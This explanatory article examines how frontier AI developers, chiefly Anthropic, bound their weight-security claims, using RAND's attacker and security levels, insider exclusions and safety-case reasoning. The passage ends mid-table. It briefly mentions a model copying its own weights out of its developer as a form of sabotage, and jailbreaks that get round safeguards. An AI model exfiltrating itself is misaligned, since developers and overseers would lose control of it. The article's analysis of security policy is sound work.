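# Excluding state-level attackers from frontier AI weight-security claims

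## What is a weight-security claim, and who counts as a state-level attacker?

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, keep most of those models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, secret. A weight-security claim is a developer's published statement that named kinds of attacker will fail to steal a model's weights. Several of these claims are bounded, meaning that they cover criminals, activists and rival companies but not the intelligence services of capable states. Anthropic's ASL-3, a set of protections for models that could give serious help with chemical or biological weapons, has a limit of this sort. The usefulness of a bounded claim depends on exactly which attackers it excludes and what a reader may conclude about them.

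### What a thief of weights gets

A language model turns text into numbers and puts those numbers through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the values it multiplies by and adds. Training sets these values, and it is expensive. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The weights are stored as enormous tables of numbers, terabytes in all, on servers in data centres. Thiergart (2025) said in the talk *Security* that some researchers still kept weights on their laptops.

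According to RAND, someone who copies the weights file needs only two other things to use the model. The first is the computing power to run it, which in 2024 cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). The second is the architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which a thief might be able to infer from the weights themselves.

A stolen copy also lacks most of the developer's safeguards. Ordinary customers send requests to the developer's servers, where filters check them, monitoring systems record them and staff can ban accounts. A thief who runs the model on other machines bypasses all of this. The developer also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and a stolen copy keeps that training because it is stored in the weights. But whoever holds the weights can undo it with further training, which is why Thiergart ranks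 the loss of safety training, together with the loss of control over who uses the model and for what, as far worse than the loss of intellectual property.

A report by the US government agency NTIA on models whose weights anyone may download also finds that misuse is harder to monitor when people run a model themselves than when they reach it through the developer's interface. NTIA notes that large models tend to need commercial data centres, which affects how well legal tools such as take-down requests can limit their spread. Such tools might help against a criminal gang renting processors, but they are much weaker against a government with its own data centres. The developer also cannot recall a leaked copy. In 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

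### RAND's grades of attacker and defence

A security claim has little content until the developer names the attacker, because any security measure will stop someone. The usual vocabulary for describing attackers comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and five colleagues. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo describes the definitions as originating in that report, and later writers have adopted them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a catalogue of controls developed with frontier laboratories and government partners, credits RAND for the term "SL5".

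Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at weights, and graded attackers by operational capacity (OC), meaning the resources available to a single operation.

| Grade | People and time | Budget | Infrastructure and access | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | None beforehand | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
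| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Lone professionals; capable groups on minor jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer means | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders also have sensitive access | Criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
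| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | Leading state-sponsored groups; many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built over decades, plus the state resources of OC4 | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

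Each grade includes the abilities of the grades below it, and the authors treat the boundaries between grades as points on a continuum. They also note that a grade's title, such as "Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats" for OC3, is only an illustration, and that the definition applies if the two conflict.

The money column can mislead, because $10 million spread over 100 people for a year is $100,000 each, which would barely pay their salaries. An OC4 operation is far more capable than an OC3 one mostly because it draws on what the state has already paid for, including a stock of software flaws, tapped cables, and officers who do not risk prison for their work. Nevo and colleagues make a related point about pricing attacks. An analyst may estimate that a way into a popular browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, but an intelligence service that already has one and uses it in many operations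 pays far less each time.

Each grade of attacker has a matching grade of defence, from Security Level 1 (SL1) to SL5, but no level guarantees protection. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" OC1 attempts. The definitions of SL2 to SL4 use the same phrase, though SL2 and SL4 cover only "most" of the relevant operations. The SL5 definition is weaker still, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" operations of the top grade.

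RAND also gives each level a benchmark, a list of measures that experts thought roughly sufficient. The SL3 list includes two independent layers of security, the SL4 list four and the SL5 list eight. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight store, and at SL5 the store has no connection to the outside world except for production use. RAND stresses that the lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company that says "We are at SL3" could therefore mean that criminal syndicates would probably fail to steal its weights, or that it has worked through the SL3 list. The second claim is easier to check but does not guarantee the first. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel, keeps the 2024 definitions unchanged but renames the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5, because it adds a parallel set for research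 know-how.

People commonly read SL3 as "safe from everyone except states". *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), which retells a *Financial Times* story, explains the level this way. The reading is understandable because the definitions first mention state resources at OC4, and the examples under OC3 are gangs, terrorists, employees and industrial spies.

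RAND's feasibility scores support the same conclusion. For each attack vector, the experts estimated the chance that one operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic defences. Success meant a real step towards obtaining the weights, not necessarily obtaining them. Planting a spy among job candidates gets the lowest score, a chance of up to 20 per cent, for OC1 to OC3, but 40–60 per cent for OC4 and above 80 per cent for OC5. For ready access to many zero-days (software flaws still unknown to those who could fix them), the estimate rises from 20–40 per cent at OC3 to 60–80 per cent at OC4.

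It is unclear how many attacks only states can carry out. "Securing AI Model Weights" describes about a dozen attacks as likely infeasible for non-state actors, then gives the number that OC1 to OC3 attackers likely cannot carry out as eight, while its table lists nine. "Infeasible" is also too strong a term for attacks with up to a 20 per cent chance of success, since five independent attempts at 20 per cent each would have about a two in three chance of succeeding at least once.

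The common reading is a fair shorthand, but the definition of OC3 doesn't depend on the attacker's nationality. A small country's service that assigns ten people and half a million dollars to an attack, without using special state resources, is an OC3 attacker, and an SL3 system should probably stop it.

SL4 and SL5 differ in how highly the attacker prioritizes the target, since the same agency of the same country can mount both kinds of operation. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, whereas OC5 covers the handful they care about most. A developer with SL4 security can expect to withstand most of a capable state's routine operations until its model becomes one of that state's top targets, and the developer may never learn that this has happened. The phrase "secure against state actors" is therefore ambiguous, because it could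 describe either SL4 or SL5, and RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

The experts also agreed less about the upper levels. They largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require and argued over details at SL3, but they disagreed in principle about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

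### Three ways to define "state-level"

RAND sorts attackers by resources. Developers, journalists and officials often sort them by identity instead, and call an attacker state-level if it belongs to a government or works for one. Engineers may prefer to sort by technique, and call an attack state-level if it needs methods that only states are thought to have, such as planting employees or reading secrets from a machine's stray electrical emissions. The three approaches usually agree, but a hypothetical case shows how they can differ.

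Suppose nine former intelligence officers set up a private firm. A foreign ministry pays them $900,000 to obtain a model's weights within eight months, but gives them no other support, such as legal cover, wiretaps or a store of zero-days. One of them gets a job at the developer under a false name and copies the weights some months later.

This is a state attack by identity, because a government ordered it, but its resources are those of an OC3 operation, well within what SL3 should stop. Its technique is state-level, because RAND's experts thought candidate placement was likely infeasible below OC4. A developer who had claimed SL3 would have promised that this theft would probably fail, while one who had excluded "state actors", meaning anyone in a government's service, would have promised nothing about it.

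If the customer were a rival company instead, the firm, the money, the false name and the copying would all stay the same. The developer's guards would face the same events, and its logs would record the same things. But under a definition based on the attacker's identity, this would no longer be a state attack, so the first developer's promise would now cover it.

This is a good reason to define state-level attackers by their resources when judging whether a defence will hold. By that definition, a state-level attacker has the skill, money, time and legal cover of a capable state's intelligence service, whether or not it belongs to a state. Definitions based on identity or technique are also useful. Courts and diplomats need to know who gave the order, and security teams can rehearse specific techniques but not an attacker's budget. However, the attacker's identity often comes to light long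 after the theft, if at all, and lists of techniques go out of date. RAND marks several of its scores, including those for social engineering and for attacks on AI software, as liable to change very rapidly. Even the resource definition depends partly on identity, because private wealth can buy skill and time but only a government can provide legal cover.

### Claim, assumption, scope and residual risk

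A weight-security claim is usually one part of a larger argument that a company can safely release a model or keep running it. Engineers call such an argument a safety case when it is written out in full, with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use under stated assumptions. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long prepared safety cases for regulators. A safety case is structured so that critics can find the exact step they disagree with.

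In a much simplified safety case, a developer might argue that offering its AI model to the public will not appreciably help anyone make a biological weapon. The developer would claim that filters and monitoring stop customers from getting that help, and that nobody can bypass the filters by running a private copy, because the weights are secure. Each claim needs evidence. For weight security, the evidence might be the results of tests in which hired specialists tried to steal the weights.

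RAND's own analysis rests on several assumptions. Nevo and colleagues assume that frontier models are very large and will grow, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. If somebody found a way to shrink such a model to a small file without ruining its performance, the measures that depend on this assumption would protect less. In most of their analysis of states, they also assume that the attacker is a foreign government stealing in secret. They warn that protecting weights is significantly harder for a developer in a country whose security services have a history of using state power against domestic targets.

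A claim's scope is the range of cases it covers, which here means the range of attackers. People easily confuse scope with assumption, because a developer can use either one to exclude states. "We assume that no capable state will try to steal these weights" is a statement about the world that may be false, and a critic can bring evidence against it. A developer who instead writes "Our claim covers attackers up to OC3" has made no claim about states, so facts about states can't refute it, and readers get no assurance from it that the weights are secure against them.

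Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for the protections named in the argument. For a bounded claim, some of this risk comes from attackers within the scope, since "likely thwart" allows for a criminal gang occasionally succeeding. The rest comes from attackers the claim does not cover, and the developer's evidence sets no upper limit on that part. Suppose a developer shows that attackers up to OC3 have at most a 1 per cent chance of stealing the weights in a given year. This evidence is equally consistent with stronger attackers having no chance and with their having a 50 per cent chance. The total risk is at most 1 per cent in the first case and, if the two risks are independent, up to 1 − (0.99 × 0.5), or 50.5 per cent, in the second.

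"Out of scope" means that the developer makes no claim about a risk. A risk may be excluded because it is small, but a large risk can be excluded too. The scope chapter of RAND's 2024 report has exclusions of both kinds. Nevo and colleagues leave out models that a developer has already released to the public, because guarding one copy of a file that anyone can download achieves nothing. They also leave out the secrecy of source code, training data and model architecture, although they say that these play "a crucial role" in the security of an AI system. Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues addressed part of what the report had excluded, the know-how in developers' code, documents and heads, and called protecting it a matter of national security.

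## Which attackers do developers' standards and safety cases leave out?

Of the large developers, Anthropic gives the most detailed account of the attackers it does not claim to stop. Its ASL-3 protections exclude three groups: state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and employees with access to the systems that handle the weights. Google DeepMind uses RAND levels, Microsoft and xAI each describe the attackers in a short phrase, and OpenAI, Meta and Amazon describe their security without specifying a level of attacker. The exact wording matters because small edits to Anthropic's text have removed whole groups of people from its claim.

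### Anthropic's two lists

Anthropic manages catastrophic risk under its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which is built on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger protections. The first version, from September 2023, still covered states under ASL-3. Anthropic aimed to make non-state attackers unlikely to steal the weights and states unable to steal them without significant expense. The October 2024 rewrite listed the attackers that were in and out of scope. Those lists appear in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), whose change log records only one later change to them, in a footnote about insiders.

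Anthropic claims to be highly protected against activist hackers, criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, its own employees (within limits) and state-sponsored programmes that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". The claim therefore covers a state agency that sends the same phishing email to thousands of companies or scans the internet for servers with a known flaw. It no longer covers that agency once the agency specifically targets Anthropic, for instance by recruiting an employee or by building a novel attack chain (a new sequence of exploits that leads from the outside to the weights).

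Anthropic also leaves out "a small number (~10)" of non-state actors that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attack chains from zero-days. It doesn't name them or explain how it counted them, so an outsider cannot tell whether a particular gang or company is one of these groups.

The exclusions define state-level attackers by identity, resources and technique all at once. A government's targeted programme is out of scope however little it spends, while resources and technique determine whether other attackers are excluded. For example, the hypothetical firm of nine former intelligence officers might get one of its members hired by a developer. If a foreign ministry is paying the firm, it counts as a state-sponsored programme working through an insider, and Anthropic makes no claim about it. The same firm working for a rival company counts as a corporate espionage team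 and is in scope, at least until its member gains access to the weights.

The companies that rent computing power to Anthropic are harder to classify. A critical essay, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, finds it highly unlikely that Amazon and Google are among the ten excluded groups. An attack by a cloud provider would have no state behind it and would need no new chain of zero-days, since the provider already runs the machines. The essay's reading fits the text, because corporate espionage teams are in scope and nothing in the list exempts a team that works for a supplier.

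Anthropic's in-scope list refers to "internal employees", which most readers would take to mean its own, though Anthropic could argue that a cloud provider's staff are insiders too. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic does require third parties that host its models to have equivalent controls, including protection against insider threats and an approval process for access. Those requirements help against a rogue technician at the provider, but much less against a provider whose management has decided to take the weights.

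### The footnote on insiders

Before version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, Anthropic had expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable people inside the company who work for a government, willingly or not. The new footnote excludes all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, whether or not a state is involved. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision in its log of policy updates.

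Anthropic classifies insiders as "sophisticated" or "basic" by their access rather than their skill. A sophisticated insider is anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. A basic insider is anyone who does not have such access, so a highly skilled programmer in another department may be basic. The definitions overlap, since an employee who does not have access but can request it fits both.

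Employees who would first have to break into the weight systems, as an outsider would, remain in scope. The revision was short but significant. Suppose an engineer with approved access copies the weights to sell them, and no government is involved. Before 14 May 2025, employees were in scope and no stated exclusion applied to this engineer, but since then the engineer has been out of scope. Anthropic's main argument for the change was that large-scale misuse is more likely to follow a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably gets round a model's safeguards) than a theft.

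The footnote also distinguishes ASL-3 from RAND's SL3, which is easy to confuse with it because they share a number. A developer at SL3 claims that a disgruntled engineer with sensitive access would probably fail to steal the weights, which a developer at ASL-3 does not claim. Anthropic's policy cites the RAND study as guidance to follow where appropriate but does not commit ASL-3 to any RAND level.

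Anthropic still has controls that apply to these employees. Anyone who needs the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval, and their access then expires. In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans for ASL-3 that included eliminating persistent, high-privilege access to weights. This would make theft harder but would not shrink the excluded group, because that group also includes people who can request temporary access.

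### What Anthropic declared when it activated ASL-3

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for its model Claude Opus 4 in the same month, May 2025. It had not established that the model needed this protection and described the step as precautionary. It put into effect the version of the security standard that included the new footnote.

Anthropic worded the exclusions more broadly in the activation report than in the policy. It excluded "nation-state attackers" without specifying that they must be targeting the company, although it kept "undifferentiated attacks" from state-sponsored groups in scope. Where the policy excludes about ten non-state groups, the report excludes "APT-level actors". APT stands for advanced persistent threat, the security industry's term for skilled intruders who stay inside a network for a long time. Analysts apply the term to far more than ten groups, including many that work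 for states and some that are criminal. Since Anthropic reprints the policy's list in an appendix to the report, the narrower exclusion is presumably the official one.

A shorter announcement, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, describes the controls as "primarily targeting threats from sophisticated non-state actors". Across both texts, Anthropic aims its defences at sophisticated non-state groups and makes no claim about APT-level ones. It gives no budget, team size or length of time for either label, so it is hard to tell where one ends and the other begins, a problem that using RAND's grades would have avoided.

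Anthropic has some defences against the attackers it excludes from its security claims. The six routes of attack in the activation report include coercing employees and compromising cloud providers, both of which a state might well try. One of the main new controls, a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, works the same way whoever the intruder is. Because the weights are so large, the limit makes stealing them slow, which gives the security team a chance to notice the theft. Anthropic called its first version preliminary, but expected the limits to become tight enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise got deep into its systems.

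### The 2026 policy and risk reports

Until 2026, Anthropic's scheme addressed state attackers. Under Version 2.2, a standard called ASL-4 would protect against "model-weight theft by state-level adversaries". Anthropic required at least this level of security for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and expected to require it for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. It had not yet written the standard's requirements.

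Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, replaced this scheme on 24 February 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company sets its own plans beside more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It says that it cannot commit to the recommendations alone. The policy no longer has a list of attackers in and out of scope, but the recommendations show which attackers Anthropic thinks a developer should have an argument about:

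- For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the argument should cover "individual users and relatively small teams". It will probably require precautions against "opportunistic theft" of weights. Anthropic's own plan is to maintain or improve on ASL-3.
- For models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, the recommendation rises to security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic's own plan is protection at least as strong as ASL-3.
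- For models that could automate the work of large research teams, the argument should cover users backed by "top-tier states", again with security roughly at SL4, and malicious insiders up to the chief executive. Anthropic plans research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers.

Anthropic thus recommends, for the two more dangerous kinds of model, a level of security that it does not promise to reach itself. For the least dangerous kind, it recommends only stopping "opportunistic" attackers, the word Version 2.2 used for those that ASL-2, the company's baseline, should stop. Anthropic's own ASL-3 therefore goes further than what it asks of others for that kind of model.

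Security at SL4 might also not support the argument that Anthropic asks for in the recommendation about top-tier states. SL4 does not cover the few operations that the most capable states care about most, and stealing a model that could automate AI research is an obvious candidate for one of them. Anthropic allows for this to some extent, since it wants requirements matched to the strongest plausible attackers. It also adds a new kind of exclusion, under which actors bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime, which does not yet exist, need not count as threats to one another's weights.

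Anthropic has moved its attacker lists to its periodic risk reports. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February and describes the limits of ASL-3 in three places. The chapter on known weapons describes theft as difficult for most attackers, "excluding sophisticated insiders and attackers with nation-state backing". An appendix on protection levels repeats the policy's two outside groups and adds sophisticated insiders, which moves that exclusion from the footnote to the main list. A second appendix, on weight security, excludes sophisticated insiders and "nation-state attackers with capabilities like novel zero-day attack chains".

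The appendix on protection levels and the chapter differ on untargeted state campaigns. The appendix excludes only programmes that specifically target Anthropic, so a state's mass phishing stays in scope, whereas the chapter's wording excludes every state-backed attacker. The appendix is the better guide because it is where Anthropic defines ASL-3, but the report, unlike Version 2.2, has no list of in-scope attackers that would settle the question.

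The appendix on protection levels also extends the exclusions beyond theft. In Version 2.2 they applied only to the security standard. In the February report, Anthropic gives ASL-3 two aims, to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and to protect the weights from theft, and puts the three groups out of scope for both. Read literally, this means the company also makes no ASL-3 claim about a state team that opens ordinary customer accounts and tries to get past the filters. The broader wording may be an accident of drafting.

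The second risk report followed on 14 August 2026 and covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Its appendix 6.4 deals with weight security. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog rud.is, lists the attackers in scope as cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The report still excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of zero-days. As in February, the appendix describes ten security controls, but Anthropic has now redacted caveats on six of them without saying which.

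In its August report, according to rud.is, Anthropic writes that no frontier developer, including itself, currently meets the higher bar. In February it had said only that defending against such attackers would take security investments beyond what it had achieved so far. The admission about its own security is credible, because the company knows its own systems and gains nothing from understating their security. Its claim about competitors is weaker evidence, because it cannot inspect their systems and has some interest in not appearing to lag behind them.

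The wording has changed as follows.

| Document | State attackers left out | Other outsiders left out | Insiders left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy 2.2, May 2025 | Programmes that specifically target the company | About ten groups with state-level means and new zero-day chains | Those with access to weight systems or able to request it; those a state has compromised |
| Anthropic, activation report, May 2025 | Nation-state attackers, except in undifferentiated attacks | "APT-level actors" | Sophisticated and state-compromised insiders |
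| Anthropic, February 2026, appendix on protection levels | Programmes that specifically target the company | About ten groups, as in policy 2.2 | Sophisticated insiders, or those with persistent access |
| Anthropic, February 2026, appendix on weight security | Those with capabilities such as new zero-day chains | None | Those with access to weight systems or able to request it |
| August 2026 report, as summarised by rud.is | Those with new zero-day chains | None | Sophisticated insiders |

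### Other developers

The other large developers give far less detail. All of them revise their frameworks often, and the wording compared here comes from the 2025 versions.

Google DeepMind is the only developer to use RAND's scale, which defines each security level by the attackers it should stop. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. SL2 should stop lone professionals at most, so the recommendation for the first group leaves out criminal syndicates as well as states. This is a lower standard than ASL-3, which covers a similar danger. However, the recommendation is a minimum for a class of models, and Google's actual protection of its weights may be much better.

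Microsoft and xAI name attackers without using a scale. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) calls for high-risk models to be secured against most cybercrime groups and insider threats. Its wording on insiders is broader than Anthropic's because it does not exclude employees with access to the weights. xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025) claims security sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. This limits the claim to non-state actors but does not specify whether a criminal group that works part-time for a government counts as one.

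OpenAI, Meta and Amazon neither list the attackers they defend against nor name a RAND security level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 describes the kinds of security practice the company expects for its more dangerous models, such as layered defences and strict access management. In its Frontier Model Safety Framework of February 2025, Amazon promises safeguards against unauthorised access to weights. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, limits the effort required rather than the attackers covered. It calls for protecting the most dangerous models against hacking and theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable.

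| Developer | Attackers named | RAND level | Position of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, in lists | Only in its recommendations to the industry | Out of scope if they target the company |
| Google DeepMind | No | SL2 to SL4, depending on the capability | Largely out of scope below SL4 |
| Microsoft | Most cybercrime groups and insider threats | None | Outside the named groups |
| xAI | Motivated non-state actors | None | Outside the named group |
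| OpenAI | No | None | Unclear |
| Meta | No | None | Unclear |
| Amazon | No | None | Unclear |

A developer that names no attackers has not claimed to stop states, but it can look more secure than one that says it excludes them. If a foreign intelligence service stole weights from Amazon or Meta, readers could not tell from the 2025 frameworks whether the company had failed to meet its own standard. Anthropic explicitly excludes such attackers, so readers could tell that it had made no claim about such a theft.

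### How safety cases treat theft

How a safety case about misuse handles theft depends on why the developer thinks the model is safe. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model cannot give dangerous help even without its safeguards. A thief would then gain nothing dangerous, so the developer does not need to show that the weights are secure. In the testing rules of Version 2.2, Anthropic accordingly told its staff to assume theft was possible and to test models without safety training that might hide their abilities. It also wanted the results to leave some margin below the threshold, in case someone stole a model in the following months and improved it.

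In the other kind of argument, the developer accepts that the model may be dangerous and relies on safeguards such as filters and monitoring, so the argument holds only if the weights are also secure.

Anthropic used both kinds of argument in the February 2026 report. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could not yet help well-resourced teams produce new kinds of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's only mitigation for that danger was to keep monitoring the model's capabilities. Excluding states does not weaken this argument as long as the judgement about the model's abilities is right.

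For known weapons Anthropic was less sure of the model's limits, so it relied on safeguards. It went through eight ways in which someone might get sustained help with a weapon, starting with jailbreaks that anyone can find online, which it considered the likeliest. Two of the eight involve stolen weights:

- In variant 5, the person who wants the weapon steals the weights. Anthropic's answer is that theft would be "very challenging for the majority of attackers".
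- In variant 6, somebody else steals the weights and makes a version without safeguards relatively widely available. Anthropic considers this unlikely because theft is hard, and because the thief would have to spread the model without the company noticing and shutting it down. It has redacted some of the supporting detail.

Anthropic does argue about theft, but the argument is brief and covers only some attackers. "The majority of attackers" is also a weak phrase, because it doesn't account for how dangerous the attackers are. If most attackers are amateurs, security that stopped only amateurs would make the sentence true. The appendix on weight security supports a stronger claim, since its ten controls include a ban on unapproved software and the rejection of sensitive operations from unapproved networks. But it includes no estimate of how likely any class of attacker is to succeed.

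Anthropic concludes only that "individual users and relatively small teams" will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe through its products or through stolen weights. This conclusion covers only some of the people who might misuse the model, while the ASL-3 security claim covers only some of those who might steal it. If a state steals the weights and keeps them, Anthropic's argument covers neither the theft nor any misuse. If the state's copy reaches a small team, the security claim still excludes the theft, but the conclusion covers the team's misuse, which only the few sentences on variant 6 address.

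The attacker lists also cover only people and organisations. Anthropic separately considers a model copying its own weights out of the company, as one of eight ways an AI system might commit sabotage.

Researchers outside the companies have written example safety cases for developers to adapt. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that hires specialists to get past the safeguards on an AI assistant, records how much effort this takes, and uses a mathematical model to estimate how far the extra effort would deter misuse. The method makes the risk from customers measurable, but it measures only the effort of defeating safeguards on the developer's own service, which someone who steals the weights does not use. To cover thieves, the developer would have to add a claim about weight security. If it claimed to meet the ASL-3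 security standard, the extended case would still not cover an engineer with access to the weights or a state that had targeted the company.

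## What reasons are given for leaving states out, and do they hold?

Anthropic and its defenders give four reasons for leaving states out of its security claims: no company can yet keep state attackers out, present models aren't dangerous enough to require it, stronger security will come with stronger models, and if only one developer paid for that security, it would fall behind. The evidence is mostly about Anthropic because the other large developers have explained their choices much less fully.

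### Is security against states possible yet?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, defended it in his own name on the day it came out. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years their models would cross the thresholds at which the old policy implied protection against state-backed programmes. He sees no plausible way to build that protection in time unless Anthropic paused development, potentially for years, or put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar, for instance by deploying models only in very limited settings.

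When Anthropic announced the rewrite, it cited RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. But Anthropic was deciding about a lower level, since the rewrite replaced the old promise of protection against states with a recommendation of roughly SL4. RAND's judgement about SL5 does not show whether a developer could reach SL4. Karnofsky invokes SL5 only for weights that have become a top target of the best-resourced states. That comparison is fair for a model that could automate AI research, but it is a poor reason to give up on SL4 for less capable models.

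Since RAND's 2024 report, security specialists have proposed three ways to reach SL5, each with its own drawbacks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* comes from a non-profit task force with a technical group of about 100 people. Its March 2026 draft adapts ten families of controls from a US government catalogue and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

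A developer that switched it on would work on a network with no outside connections. The machines on that network that hold the weights would sit in "weight enclaves", each inside a single facility, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Large transfers between enclaves would go by encrypted disk. The task force accepts that this may make training one model across several sites infeasible. As a speculative alternative, it suggests that couriers could carry updates between sites once a day.

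Daily work would change too. At present a researcher might change a few lines of code and rerun an experiment on the weights a minute later. Under the standard, nobody could write code interactively inside an enclave, and every program would need testing and a cryptographic signature before it ran there. Staff would work in shielded rooms without wireless devices, and two people with the highest clearance would always have to be present. The draft would still allow fast research outside the enclaves, where AI models could write and run their own experiments in confined environments on the isolated network.

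Some of what the task force asks for doesn't exist yet. Current AI chips lack some of the necessary protections, and chip makers need years to add them. No method reliably detects malicious content that a capable attacker has hidden in training data. The task force is also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

Nevo proposes that the US government pay for much of this work in a national sprint. He wants the tools ready before anyone has to use them, and argues that having the option of SL5 does not in itself slow AI progress. The government would begin with a feasibility study and small pilot centres that run models but do not train them. Full-scale centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these and operate them through partnerships with companies, as it does its national laboratories. Developers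 would lose little speed during the preparation, but would slow down once they moved their work into a centre that only vetted people with a need to be there could enter.

The most optimistic assessment is RAND's own *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026), which describes SL5 facilities for inference (running trained models) and concludes that they could be built today with proven technology. The design relies on data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, and on mathematical proofs that critical components behave as specified. The operator must accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND therefore recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would suit a government department that wants one stable model for a year much better than a company that updates its products every week.

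RAND's newer report makes the 2024 quotation out of date for inference, but not for training. That leaves a serious gap, because a developer has to train a model elsewhere before moving it into a secure centre, and the centre can't protect weights that a state has already copied from the training cluster.

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security practices and was running workloads in test environments to measure how much those practices would reduce productivity. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but had not built physical security to match. The roadmap gives no figure for the lost productivity.

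SL5 is therefore still out of reach for a developer's whole operation, though parts of it are becoming possible. That is a good reason for a developer not to claim that it can stop states, but it does not by itself justify building a model that a state could steal. To justify that, the developer has to argue either that the theft would do little harm or that holding back would do more. Karnofsky, for example, accepts that Anthropic could avoid the risk by pausing but thinks the drawbacks would be too great, which is an argument about competition.

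### Does the threat call for stopping states?

ASL-3 is meant for models that could help beginners make known chemical or biological weapons. When Anthropic excluded insiders from ASL-3, it argued that large-scale misuse was more likely to follow a universal jailbreak than a theft. The change log for version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that too few employees could steal the weights to significantly affect the risk.

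The same reasoning applies to states. A jailbreak posted on a forum might reach ten thousand people, whereas an intelligence service that steals the weights and keeps them to itself adds one user, which can already hire trained biologists. Governments can also start biological weapons programmes without any AI model, and some have. On this view, spending heavily to keep states out would do little to reduce the danger that led Anthropic to adopt ASL-3.

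The argument depends on the state keeping the stolen copy to itself. If the state published the weights, or one of its officers sold them, many people could get a model without safeguards, which is the outcome Anthropic fears from a jailbreak. This would also be harder to reverse, because a developer can patch a jailbreak but can't recall copied weights. The argument is still reasonable for the state's own use of a model that mainly helps beginners.

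The argument that states with weapons programmes have little to gain from a model is weaker for models that help experts, as Anthropic recognised in 2025. Version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 31 March that year, added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a programme has money and staff but may lack the rare specialists who could solve its hardest problems. The policy was consistent at that point, because Anthropic expected to require security against states once a model crossed the threshold for helping them.

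Anthropic has since replaced the threshold twice.

| Version | What the model could do | Anthropic's own security plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Substantially help moderately resourced state programmes | Security against states, expected but not yet written | None; the policy set out only Anthropic's own commitments |
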